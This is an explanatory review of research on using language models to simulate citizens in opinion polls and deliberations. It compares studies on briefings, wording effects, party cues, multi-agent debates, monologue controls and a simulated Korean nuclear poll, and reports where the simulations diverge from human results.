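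People changed their hostility ratings by an average of 2.09 points, but their increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. A third of their ratings moved by three points or more, compared with 27% of Gemini's, and 13% moved by five or more, compared with 5% of Gemini's. Gemini's personas still shifted the average rating more, because more of them moved in the same direction. This looks like another result of the lack of variety among personas, since very similar personas make few opposing changes.

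### A briefing on pasta, gardening and chess

To test whether political content caused the shifts, Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles on topics such as the history of pasta, gardening and chess. They tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini, and the personas of both models shifted by −0.75. These articles thus appeared to reduce hostility about three and a half times as much as the weekend in Dallas did, based on the published human average.

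Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's reversal, since without it the model moves in the same direction as Gemini. The control also suggests that much of what looks like a response to information is a response to having any text inserted. If all the figures concern the same five statements, each shift can be split into two parts:

shift after the policy briefing = shift after irrelevant text + effect of the political content

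For Gemini, the shift of −1.36 would then consist of −0.75 from irrelevant text, which is 55% of the apparent response, and −0.61 from political content. The political part would be 2.9 times the published human shift, compared with 6.5 times for the whole response. For GPT-5.1, the shift of +0.50 would consist of −0.75 from irrelevant text and +1.25 from political content, so the political content would have raised hostility by 2.5 times as much as the before-and-after comparison shows.

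The subtraction is meaningless if the −0.75 averages all 20 questions in the run with irrelevant articles. Wali and Tayyab do not specify which questions it averages, but they set it beside the results for the five hostility statements, which suggests that it covers the same five. Surprisingly, models from two companies also agree to the second decimal. Wali and Tayyab have released their response data, so other researchers can check both points.

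It is unclear why an article on pasta would soften a simulated partisan. A long text at the top of the prompt may weaken the influence of the persona at the bottom, or an encyclopedic tone may encourage moderate answers. Nobody gave the articles to people, but the control group's steady warmth ratings suggest that people do not soften just from answering twice. A better way to measure a model's response to a briefing would be to compare its answers after the briefing with its answers after an irrelevant text of the same length, rather than with its answers when no text is inserted.

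### Naming the party and swapping it

Wali and Tayyab assumed that "those people" would be understood as the other party. In a further test, they named that party. Republican personas rated statements such as "Democrats just don't know enough", and Democratic personas rated the same statements about Republicans. Each persona also rated its own party. The test left out Independents, so the first column below gives the earlier result for the same 326 partisan personas, averaged from the figures for each party.

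| | "Those people" | Other party named | Own party named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.39 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.53 | −0.34 | +0.42 |

Naming the party removed more than three-quarters of Gemini's shift and brought it much closer to the human result. The largest overshoot in the study therefore depended on a vague phrase, which the model may not have connected with the other party. If human respondents understood a survey item from its context, researchers who copy it word for word may still be asking the model a different question.

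Wali and Tayyab attribute the pattern to "self-sycophancy", in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. They say GPT-5.1 follows a stereotype of hostility to the other party, while Gemini follows one of favouritism towards the persona's own party. This explanation fits GPT-5.1, whose personas became harsher on the other party and kinder to their own. It fits Gemini badly because agreeing with four of the five statements means criticising the party, so a shift of +0.42 would normally mean that Gemini's personas became more critical of their own party.

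There is also no human benchmark for calling Gemini's own-party result a reversal, because Wali and Tayyab don't report how people's responses to these statements about their own party shifted. The closest evidence is the warmth ratings from Dallas, where Democrats' warmth toward their own party rose by 2.6 points out of 100 and Republicans' fell by 1.4.

In another test, run only on Gemini, Wali and Tayyab gave each partisan persona the opposite party label and kept its other 12 attributes. The table shows the shifts on the original statements about "those people".

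| Other attributes taken from | Labelled Democrat | Labelled Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −1.49 | −1.87 |
| Republicans | −1.72 | −1.59 |

Changing the party label made a clear difference of 0.38 points for personas with Democrats' attributes. For those with Republicans' attributes, the difference was 0.13 points, which chance could explain. Wali and Tayyab infer that the label is a strong cue only for the first group, and that the other attributes also have an influence. The figures also fit a simpler pattern in which the shift is larger whenever the label and the attributes do not match. An unusual combination may define the persona less clearly, so that the inserted text has more influence. Under either interpretation, all four shifts are large, and party labels explain little of their overall size.

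### Attempted remedies

Wali and Tayyab tried several changes to the procedure and describe these changes as exploratory. The table gives the share of the hostility statements on which the model moved in the opposite direction from people. There are five statements, so 20% is one statement. The sizes for Gemini are multiples of the published human average, so the flaw in that average affects them too.

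| Change | Model | Statements reversed | Size of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5.1 | 80% | +0.50 |
| Add other participants' responses | GPT-5.1 | 20% | +0.17 |
| None | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 6.5 times human |
| Add other participants' responses | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 18 times human |
| Ask for reasoning first | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 5.7 times human |
| Put the persona before the briefing | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 5.6 times human |
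| Remove the party label | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 4.3 times human |

None of the changes corrected both the direction and the size of the shift. Adding other participants' responses reduced GPT-5.1's error but pushed Gemini's shift to almost four points on a ten-point scale, so a change that helps one model can make another worse. Raising Gemini's temperature to 0.7 did not help either, and its shift grew slightly, from −1.36 to −1.55.

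Moving the persona above the briefing is the most instructive of these changes because it alters only the order of the prompt. It corrected the direction of Gemini's shift on two statements. Wali and Tayyab suggest that this order leads the model to interpret the briefing from the person's point of view, instead of using the persona only when it answers. Their data cannot confirm that explanation, but they do show that reordering the prompt can change the direction of a finding.

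### Reddit comments and a known starting view

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, reached a different result with a smaller intervention. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three comments from a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's minds, and rated the statement again. The comments were mostly in favour, mostly against or fairly neutral. Participants also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

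Six models then simulated each participant: GPT-5.2, GPT-5-Mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt included the three comments and the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating.

For five of the six models, the final ratings were not clearly too high or too low on average. Llama's averaged 0.12 points below the human ratings. Predictions for individuals were less accurate, with average errors from 0.64 points for Gemini to 0.90 for Llama on a scale four points long. Judging these errors would require knowing how accurate a program would be if it simply repeated each person's first rating.

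People often kept their first rating, while simulated participants changed theirs more often but made smaller changes than people did. Most of the models also gave too many neutral answers and too few extreme ones. The models did not predict which comments a given person would find convincing, and the correlation between the simulated and human rankings was close to zero for every model. People disagreed about the comments, but each model tended to favour the same ones whichever persona it was given.

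Pohl and colleagues also tested wording by showing half of the participants a negated statement. "Everyone should receive Universal Basic Income" became "There should be no Universal Basic Income". This is close to equivalence framing, but the two statements are not exact opposites, because someone who wants a basic income only for the poor could reject both. The table shows how support for a basic income changed after participants read the comments.

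| | Shown the statement in favour | Shown the statement against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.43 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.54 | −0.05 | −0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.50 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

The wording had no clear effect on people's updates for any of the three topics, but those who saw the favourable statement expressed more support in their first ratings of shootouts and weight-loss drugs. The simulated participants started from the human ratings, so this effect carried over to them. The wording had a further effect on Gemini for basic income and weight-loss drugs, on Claude for basic income, and on Llama for weight-loss drugs.

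In each of these cases, the simulated participants moved away from the statement they had been shown, compared with those who saw the other version. This resembles the lean towards "no" in moral dilemmas, since disagreeing with a statement is much like answering "no" to a question. Here too, people showed no clear effect for the models to magnify. However, Pohl and colleagues tested for a framing effect in people and in each model separately. A clear effect in one group but not in another does not by itself establish that the groups differ.

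### Why one study finds overshoot and the other small steps

The two studies appear to conflict. Wali and Tayyab found that three of five models moved much too far, while Pohl and colleagues found frequent small moves and little overall bias. Differences between models cannot fully explain this, because Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies and had one of the largest overshoots in the first but only a slight bias in the second.

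One possible explanation is that Pohl and colleagues told the model each person's initial view. If the prompt states that someone strongly agrees, the model can adjust from that answer, and a large change would be conspicuous. Wali and Tayyab's prompts don't include an initial view, so the model estimates the person's view twice. Any difference between the two estimates counts as a change of belief, even if an article on chess caused it.

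Neither study tested this explanation by running the same questions both ways. Wali and Tayyab left a version with a stated starting view to future work. Pohl and colleagues had six models guess the first ratings and then update from those guesses, and all six models' final ratings differed clearly from the human ones. But a wrong first guess leads to a wrong final rating even if the update is perfect, so this result does not show that the updates became worse.

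The studies also used different measures, which can change which model looks better. Wali and Tayyab mainly report the net shift of a group, in which opposite changes cancel, while Pohl and colleagues looked at individual changes and compared final ratings. In Wali and Tayyab's data, GPT-5.1 moved in the wrong direction, but its average ratings after the briefing were closer to the human ones than Gemini's were. Averaged over the five statements, the gap was 1.15 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.43 points for Gemini. GPT-5.1 had started further from the human ratings and moved closer, while Gemini had started close and moved away.

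The response scales may explain why people appear to change their answers more in one study than in the other. In Wali and Tayyab's data, two-thirds of people's policy answers moved by at least a point, compared with a quarter to a half of the models' answers. Those people used an 11-point scale when the organizers first contacted them and again at the end of the weekend, and few would have remembered their exact first answer. Pohl and colleagues' participants used a five-point scale twice in one sitting. The simulated participants in that study were asked to simulate an update, which may have suggested that a change was expected.

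The studies also differed in subject matter. Hostility to a political party invites stereotypes in a way that penalty shootouts do not, and Wali and Tayyab's models came closer to people on policy even without a known starting view. The starting view is a plausible cause of the difference between the studies, but several other factors also differed between them.

If the starting view does matter, errors may accumulate in longer simulations, a problem Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. The first round can start from real people's views, but each later round starts from the models' own answers. Richer personas may not prevent this, since accuracy did not consistently fall when Pohl and colleagues removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models. Designers can try restating each participant's original position, though that may also make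 participants harder to persuade.

### Party cues without a persona

Information often comes with a hint about which side supports it, and such hints change how people reason. Psychologists call reasoning motivated when a goal shapes how someone handles information, whether the goal is to reach an accurate conclusion or a particular one, such as the position of one's own party. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments on motivated reasoning with ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original experiments were published between 2013 and 2016 and had 8,558 participants in total.

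One of the original experiments concerned oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill on immigrants who arrived as children. Participants read strong or weak arguments for and against each policy. Those who were also told that the parties were deeply divided over it tended to follow their own party. In another experiment, on fracking and carbon nanotubes, politicized claims about the science lowered support, while warnings and corrections helped restore it.

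Pate and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the average human and simulated answers across the versions of each experiment. Tau is the share of pairs of versions that people and the model put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. The highest value for any model in any experiment was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini. The same model scored −0.26 in the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act. Even a perfect simulator would have scored below 1 in that experiment, because only about 50 people saw each version.

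The models' support for the policy was also less consistent with their ratings of the arguments in favour than people's was. In the two experiments that measured both, the correlations between rated argument strength and support were 0.79 and 0.90 for people, and ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 for the models.

These results are weaker evidence about simulated citizens than they appear, because the main experiments used no persona. A model without a persona has no party, so it can't follow its party's position as some people do. To deal with this, Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats where the original results were split by party, reasoning that most models lean left. They added demographic personas only in the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, where the models still failed to reproduce the human pattern.

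Pate and colleagues use "base" model to mean a chatbot without a persona, though the term usually means a model without chatbot training. Wali and Tayyab assume the usual meaning when they cite this work as a sign that the trouble may not come from chatbot training. The results provide no evidence on whether it does.

Missing answers were another problem. Only three of the ten models gave enough usable answers in all four experiments, and how often answers were missing depended on the prompt's text. In the experiment on drilling and the DREAM Act, six models failed to answer especially often when the prompt contained neither arguments nor party cues. A before-and-after poll needs the answer to that kind of prompt as its baseline. If a model tends to give an opinion only after reading a briefing, researchers who drop incomplete pairs will measure the belief shift only for the questions and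 personas that produced an answer both times.

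## Simulated group discussions and their controls

The simulated voters in the briefing experiments answered alone, so nobody could point out what a briefing had left out or object to a slanted phrase. In human groups with mixed views, discussion weakens framing effects. If it did the same among simulated participants, the designer's choice of words would matter less. But adding other participants' responses did not reliably help in the simulation of America in One Room, and experiments with full debates give further reasons to doubt that simulated discussion has this effect.

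### Drift towards the model's own view

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) simulated debates between Republicans and Democrats on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Each party had 40 personas. Before the debate and after every round, participants privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. A third participant, described only as "You are an American", provided a baseline for the model's ratings without an assigned party. The main results come from GPT-3.5. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B, gave similar results. All three models are now several generations old.

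The third participant kept its rating throughout, while the partisans moved towards it, mostly in the first round. It leaned towards the Democrats on every topic except immigration, so the Republicans moved further. The partisans drifted the same way when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed it from the debate, so its arguments alone can't explain the shift. Republicans also became more moderate when they debated only other Republicans. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England by Hobolt and colleagues, in which discussion among like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters increased polarization.

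To test whether the model itself caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 answers it had given as a partisan, then reran the debates with the original persona prompts. Training on Republican answers moved all the participants, including the Democrats, towards Republican views. The same persona prompt can therefore produce a different debater after a developer updates the model. Calling the exchange a "conversation" instead of a "debate" made no significant difference.

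In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran longer debates with five models, including Llama 3.2, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Republican participants again moved towards Democratic positions, while Democrats and neutral participants mostly stayed where they were. Speaking order had a clear effect on three of the four topics. In the early rounds, all participants sounded more conservative if the Republican spoke first and more liberal if the Democrat did, but this difference had largely disappeared by the closing statements.

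Announcing the closing statement had a more lasting effect. With the announcement, Republicans ended further from their opening position than they had been in the middle rounds, by an average of 2.18 times the distance they had already moved. Without it, the average was 0.03 times. A few debates in which Republicans had hardly moved by the middle rounds could inflate this average, because the distance already moved is the divisor. Still, a human facilitator would routinely mention the last round, and few people would expect that to affect anyone's politics.

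Bandaru and colleagues found that some like-minded groups became more extreme, such as two Republicans and a neutral participant discussing immigration. This may not contradict the earlier result, because they instructed the partisans to win over the neutral participant and used Mistral 7B to score the speeches, whereas Taubenfeld and colleagues asked for private ratings. A participant told to persuade others may sound more extreme without giving a more extreme answer in private.

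### Discussion with nobody listening

Drift during a debate does not show that the other participants caused it. Jang and colleagues tested this by rerunning their six-person discussions as monologues, in which each participant saw only its own earlier contributions. The personas, the even starting split, the three rounds and the private votes stayed the same. The six models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-6-luna, GPT-6-sol, Qwen 3.8-flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1, all with reasoning switched off.

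The debates looked like successful deliberation. Between 35% and 50% of participants changed sides over the three rounds, and on six of seven questions the even split became a clear majority. The eighth question, about working parents, had too few personas holding one of the positions to form an evenly split group. Participants responded to specific points more often as the rounds went on, and the number of distinct reasons each gave nearly doubled.

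Participants changed sides almost as often in monologues (39% to 44%, depending on the model) as in debates (41% to 50%). The table shows the average number of GPT-6-sol's six participants who supported the first position at the end. Every room started with three supporters. The last column converts the share of human survey respondents who supported that position to the same scale.

| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue | Human survey |
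|---|---|---|---|
| Environment or economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 | 4.1 |
| Penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 | 3.2 |
| Climate adaptation or renewables | 5.95 | 6.00 | 4.2 |
| Solar and wind or recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 | 3.0 |
| More childcare or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 | 3.5 |
| Tax breaks or cash for families | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
| Easier housing loans or reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 | 3.2 |

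In five of the six models, the 90% confidence interval for the average difference between debate and monologue lay within half a participant of zero, while Qwen's ran from 0.16 to 0.68. For most of these questions, then, a designer could have predicted the group's verdict without letting the simulated participants hear each other.

These averages understate the influence of other participants. On most questions the rooms ended almost unanimous in both conditions, so discussion could make little difference. The exception is the penalties question, the only one on which GPT-6-sol's personas had been fairly evenly divided beforehand. On that question, the debates ended with an average of half a participant more in favour of penalties. Averages can also hide changes within rooms, because debate could make half of the rooms unanimous in one direction and half in the other without changing the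 mean.

Jang and colleagues therefore compared the debate with the monologue room by room and subtracted the difference between two runs of the same monologue. The remaining difference for GPT-6-sol was 0.32 participants per room overall and 1.20 on penalties. Other participants seem to matter most where the model has no strong lean. This is somewhat reassuring for designers, because people convene assemblies on contested questions, but GPT-6-sol lacked a strong lean on only one of its seven questions.

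In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), 94% to 99% of the groups that initially disagreed were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% when members reconsidered on their own. When a group of three started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous, the initial majority won in 73% to 83% of cases, including cases in which it was wrong. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) also reports rapid convergence on biased decisions, for example when models judge which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Both the consensus and the bias weakened at higher temperatures, so a setting unrelated to the question can also affect the verdict.

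### Why a monologue changes votes

In the monologues, speaking moved the rooms in one direction. The rooms had stayed close to an even split when participants retook the survey without speaking, which suggests that unstable answers don't explain the movement. Instability was a possible reason because, on most questions, Jang and colleagues had to fill half of each balanced room with personas that had given an unusual answer, and some of those answers may have been accidents that would change if the personas were asked again.

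The prompts may explain how a participant can switch sides without anyone persuading it. The instruction to speak includes the persona, the two positions and any earlier contributions, but not the participant's first vote. A persona that had voted for renewables might therefore open by arguing for adaptation, as most of GPT-6-sol's personas would. That speech is then part of the prompt for the next vote, and the model answers in line with it.

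Jang and colleagues also ran rooms in which all participants started in agreement. With GPT-6-sol, rooms ended in similar positions on six of the seven questions, whether they started unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. In the most extreme case, GPT-6-luna rooms where all six participants initially preferred a better curriculum ended with all six in favour of more childcare. Six people who agree and hear no outside objection would be unlikely to adopt the opposite view.

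Participants' starting positions did affect their final ones in some cases. On climate technology, GPT-6-luna's rooms ended with 6.0 participants favoring solar and wind when everyone had started in favor, 4.2 when the room had started evenly split, and 2.3 when nobody had started in favor.

These endpoints are hard to describe as drift towards a model's default view, because the default depends on the prompt. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol almost always put renewables before climate adaptation, yet its rooms ended almost unanimous for adaptation, which most of its personas had chosen in the survey. On climate technology, neither the answers GPT-4.1-mini gave without a persona nor its personas' survey answers predicted how its rooms would end. The former correspond to 5.9 votes out of six for solar and wind and the latter to 4.0, but the rooms ended between 1.5 and 2.8.

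### One restated line

If the first speech matters because the participant has not been reminded of its position, a reminder should stop the drift. Jang and colleagues added the line "You support the … side" to the prompt for the first speech, filling in the participant's own survey answer. The line did not appear in later rounds or in the voting prompt. In a further condition, they hid each participant's own speeches from it when it voted. The table shows the percentage of participants who changed sides.

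| Model | No reminder | One-line reminder | Reminder, own speeches hidden at the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 48 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6-luna | 49 | 15 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 | 1 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 44 | 9 | 47 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 46 | 11 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.8-flash | 44 | 5 | 32 |

The reminder sharply reduced movement in every model, and hiding the participants' own speeches restored much of it. In a smaller test with GPT-6-sol, hiding a speech by another participant on the same side did not have this effect. The votes therefore seem to depend mainly on what each participant has just said, as the monologues suggested. Jang and colleagues do not claim to know why. The model may be keeping its answers consistent, being swayed by the reasons it produces, or treating the reminder as an instruction to defend a side.

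The reminder worked almost as well in another version, where Jang and colleagues used the human survey to assign each participant a side and the reminder named that side instead of the participant's own. GPT-6-sol's participants then switched in 1% of cases, compared with 50% when they weren't told their side. The 50% figure hardly reflects changes of mind, since those participants had never seen the position they were counted as leaving.

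One sentence can therefore make the same simulated citizens almost immovable instead of very changeable. Jang and colleagues have no human figures for these questions, so they cannot tell which version is more realistic. The reminder is realistic in that real participants remember their views when they arrive. But the Dallas poll showed that many real participants change their minds after discussion, and GPT-6-sol's participants no longer did so with the reminder.

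A thoughtful and courteous transcript is poor evidence that anyone's argument affected the result. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored GPT-6-sol's debates for quality of justification, concern for the common good, respect and responsiveness to others. Rooms in which nobody changed sides scored at least as high as the others on everything except the common good, and 86% of their participants gave reasons for both sides, compared with 61% in rooms where someone did change sides. The monologues also scored at least as well as the debates wherever the two could be compared. These scores are rough, since two human annotators agreed only weakly with each other on justification.

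### The Shin-Kori poll

In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The organizers surveyed the panel before it received information, after presentations and study materials, and after three days of deliberation. Among those who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0%, 59.3% and 59.2% in the three surveys.

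Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants for each model from first-survey records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. They selected the records to match the panel's initial opinions. Each participant took the survey, read a short summary of the case for each side and answered again. The participants then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six. The same participants also completed a sealed monologue and a debate with a reminder, this time of the real respondent's first answer. The table gives the percentage in favour of resuming.

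| | At the start | After information | After debate | After monologue | After debate with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 | 43.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 | 51.8 |
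| Qwen 3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The simulated panels started between 29% and 89%, although the researchers had matched the real respondents' opinions. The persona prompts included the respondents' attributes but not their answers, so the models had to infer the answers. In 21 comparisons where real groups differed by more than 5 points, each model ranked the groups correctly in at least 17, far better than on the environmental and family questions. Party affiliation, which the personas for those questions lacked, may have helped. The levels were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, depending on the model.

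The summaries lowered support for resuming by 5 to 28 points in five of the six models, a reversal of the real panel's 2.3-point rise. GPT-6-luna and Qwen ended close to the panel's 59.3%, but only because they started too high and moved in the wrong direction. DeepSeek moved in the right direction, by 5.3 points, from a much lower starting point.

The reversals are weaker evidence than they appear because the people and the models read different materials. The models read summaries of about 340 Korean characters each, which Jang and colleagues wrote for this study, while the panel had presentations and much fuller materials. The summary of the case for halting lists Fukushima, a recent earthquake and 3.8 million people living within 30 kilometres, and at that length it may be the more persuasive text. Giving the two summaries to a new sample of Koreans would show whether the models or the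 summaries caused the fall.

After the debate, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the real panel's recommendation, though GPT-4.1-mini's majority was very thin. Debate changed support by up to 18 points, compared with 0.1 in the real session. Again, a monologue gave similar results, differing from the debate's by at most 9 points.

The range across the models also narrowed, from 60 points at the start to fewer than 19 after the debate. All six had converged on a verdict that the real panel rejected, so an official who ran the simulation on several models to check its reliability might be wrongly reassured by their agreement.

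With the reminder, five of the six models produced a small majority for resuming. This improvement mostly reflects information that the researchers had put into the prompt. For 30% to 49% of the participants who received a reminder, it gave a different side from the one they had chosen after the summaries, and 88% to 100% of these participants ended on the side given in the reminder. If officials already have a survey of real opinions, a simulation that repeats the survey answers adds little.

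The human figures are stable, but they exclude undecided people, who fell from 35.8% of the panel at first to 3.3% at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Many undecided people made up their minds, and they divided in roughly the same proportions as those who had already decided.

Jang and colleagues repeated the first and last surveys with an undecided option. Depending on the model, 11% to 67% of simulated participants chose it in the first survey and 0% to 27% chose it after the debate. All the models reproduced the fall in indecision, but often started with the wrong share of undecided participants. Even a plausible final three-way split would not show whether the right participants had made up their minds.

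### The same argument from four sources

If simulated participants react mostly to their own words, the stated source of an argument should also matter. Jang and colleagues gave each Shin-Kori participant an argument against the position it had taken after the summaries. They kept the wording the same but attributed the argument to another participant, an expert, the participant's own last turn, or nobody. The table shows the percentage of participants who then sided with the argument.

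| Model | Own last turn | No source | Expert | Another participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-sol | 93 | 75 | 34 | 18 |
| GPT-6-luna | 92 | 91 | 76 | 57 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91 | 43 | 42 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 83 | 37 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81 | 36 | 15 | 19 |
| Qwen 3.8-flash | 85 | 42 | 16 | 11 |

Every model gave less weight to an argument attributed to another participant than to the same argument without a source. In five of six models, another participant was the least persuasive source. This may help explain why debate and monologue end with such similar results. It also explains how participants can readily change their votes in one setting and keep them in another, since they follow almost any argument that the prompt presents as their own.

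The source of an argument is relevant information, so a different response to an expert and a neighbour need not be a mistake. The direction of the effect is harder to defend, because naming an expert would normally add some weight to an argument. Here it reduced the number of switches in all six models, though only slightly in GPT-4.1-mini, possibly because models treat an unattributed statement as part of their instructions or background facts, and a named speaker as someone they are free to disagree with. Jang and colleagues did not run the test on people, so it cannot show how far the models' behaviour differs from people's.

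### Renaming the plant

The models might also have memorized the real outcome. When asked directly, without a persona, all six gave the correct answer, that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Jang and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with a fictional plant, "Garam units 1 and 2", removing the date and most local place names but keeping the arguments and figures.

No model's final result came more than 2 points closer to the real panel's, and three moved further away, so remembering the outcome does not explain why the simulation failed. If anything, remembering the recommendation should have made the models favour resuming more, and losing that influence may be one reason three of them moved further away.

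The control also tests the effect of wording, which was large for some models. After the debate, GPT-6-luna's support for resuming was 45.0% with the real name and 18.7% with the fictional one. Claude Haiku's support was 36.9% with the real name and 20.3% with the fictional one, and GPT-6-sol's was 44.2% and 37.3%. The other three models changed by less than 2 points. Before any information was provided, support was 14 to 26 points lower with the fictional name in four of the six models. By comparison, when Jang and colleagues reran the first survey with the real name, no model's result varied by more than 4.4 points.

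This is close to equivalence framing, since the case for each side stayed almost the same. It is not a pure example, because an informed reader can infer things from a real project's name and date that the summaries leave out, and Koreans might respond to the change too. Discussion did not remove the difference, which in GPT-6-luna was 26.3 points both at the start and after three rounds of debate.

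### Rewording the statement under debate

The clearest reversal of a simulated group's verdict comes from an older experiment, reported by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. Using Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they simulated 140 participants discussing the Ship of Theseus, a ship whose parts have all been replaced over time. The participants discussed the statement that the ship is the same in some runs and that it is different in others. Each held one of seven opinions, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In every exchange, one participant argued for its opinion and another responded by accepting the argument and moving one step towards that opinion, rejecting it and moving one step away, or ignoring it and not moving.

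The population came to agree with whichever statement it had received, both when opinions were spread evenly at the start and when half of the participants strongly agreed and half strongly disagreed. Groups that started with an equivalent mix of opinions therefore reached opposite conclusions about whether the ship was the same, depending on the wording.

A third set of runs started with all participants opposed to the statement, most of them strongly. Mistral's participants still came to agree with it, while Llama's kept disagreeing. These runs are a less clean test of wording, because opponents of "the ship is the same" and opponents of "the ship is different" hold opposite views. Changing the statement therefore also changed the view participants started with.

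Discussion spread the effect rather than correcting it. Mistral's participants readily accepted arguments from those who agreed with the statement and mostly resisted arguments from those who disagreed. When opinions started evenly spread, Llama's participants accepted almost every kind of argument. In the journal version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), Cau and colleagues describe a preference for opinions that are more agreeable relative to the framing of the discussion.

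This is the opposite of the lean towards "no" in the experiments on moral dilemmas, and it resembles the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. But it may not be a magnified version of that tendency. Cau and colleagues tested no people, and a human group that starts out evenly divided would probably not reach the opposite conclusion if "same" were changed to "different". The two models are also small and old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with a current model and a policy question.

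The experiment does show why a simulation needs to be run with both versions of its statement. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three influences on simulated dialogues: the model's default stance on the topic, a tendency to agree with the prompted statement, and a pull towards the participant who starts. If a group ends up agreeing with "the ship is the same", either of the first two could be the cause, and only a second run with "the ship is different" can separate them.

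A follow-up by Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, used only the first statement. It found that the outcome depends on the model, the relative size of the opposing camps and how often members of different camps meet. Without the second statement, it is hard to tell how much of any movement towards agreement is specific to the topic.

### Instructions about tone

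A facilitator can also influence a group by asking its members to look for common ground or to challenge one another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested similar instructions without a facilitator. Groups of two or three models debated 50 political and social questions, answering as themselves and not as simulated citizens. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6 and the open models Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. Before each contribution, the speaker received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction.

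The tone changed what the models said about one another much more than it changed their answers. Across combinations of models, they reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of friendly replies, compared with 10% to 19% of hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without seeing the instructions largely confirmed these labels. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last answer was the same as its first.

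Qian's debaters were much steadier than the participants in Jang and colleagues' debates that had no reminder, probably in part because Qian's prompts included everyone's initial answers, which would act much like the restated line. Qian's debaters also had no assigned persona to drift from.

The design does not show whether a friendly meeting reaches a different verdict from a hostile one, because Qian set the tone for each contribution and a single debate could contain all three tones. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed only a facilitator's instructions in a simulated deliberation and compared the groups' verdicts. No experiment appears to have given both human and simulated groups the same policy question to discuss in two equivalent wordings, so no magnitude ratio is yet available for the effect of framing on a group's verdict.

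### What a three-round session leaves out

The real Shin-Kori session lasted three days and included moderators, expert presentations and questions to the experts. In the simulation, six participants each spoke three times, for two to four sentences, so the whole discussion was 36 to 72 sentences long. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their version is thinner. The simulation tests whether this short exchange has the same effect as the entire session, but it cannot show which missing part would have made a difference.

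Some of the failures do not depend on the length of the session. The simulated panels were wrong about initial opinion, so even a better discussion would have started from that error. The finding that other participants hardly matter is more open to revision. A participant who can question an engineer about earthquake standards and then hear a neighbour's reaction to the answer has more reason to listen than one who receives a few sentences of familiar argument. A richer simulation could add the experts and keep a version of the sealed monologue, in which each participant hears the experts but not the other citizens.

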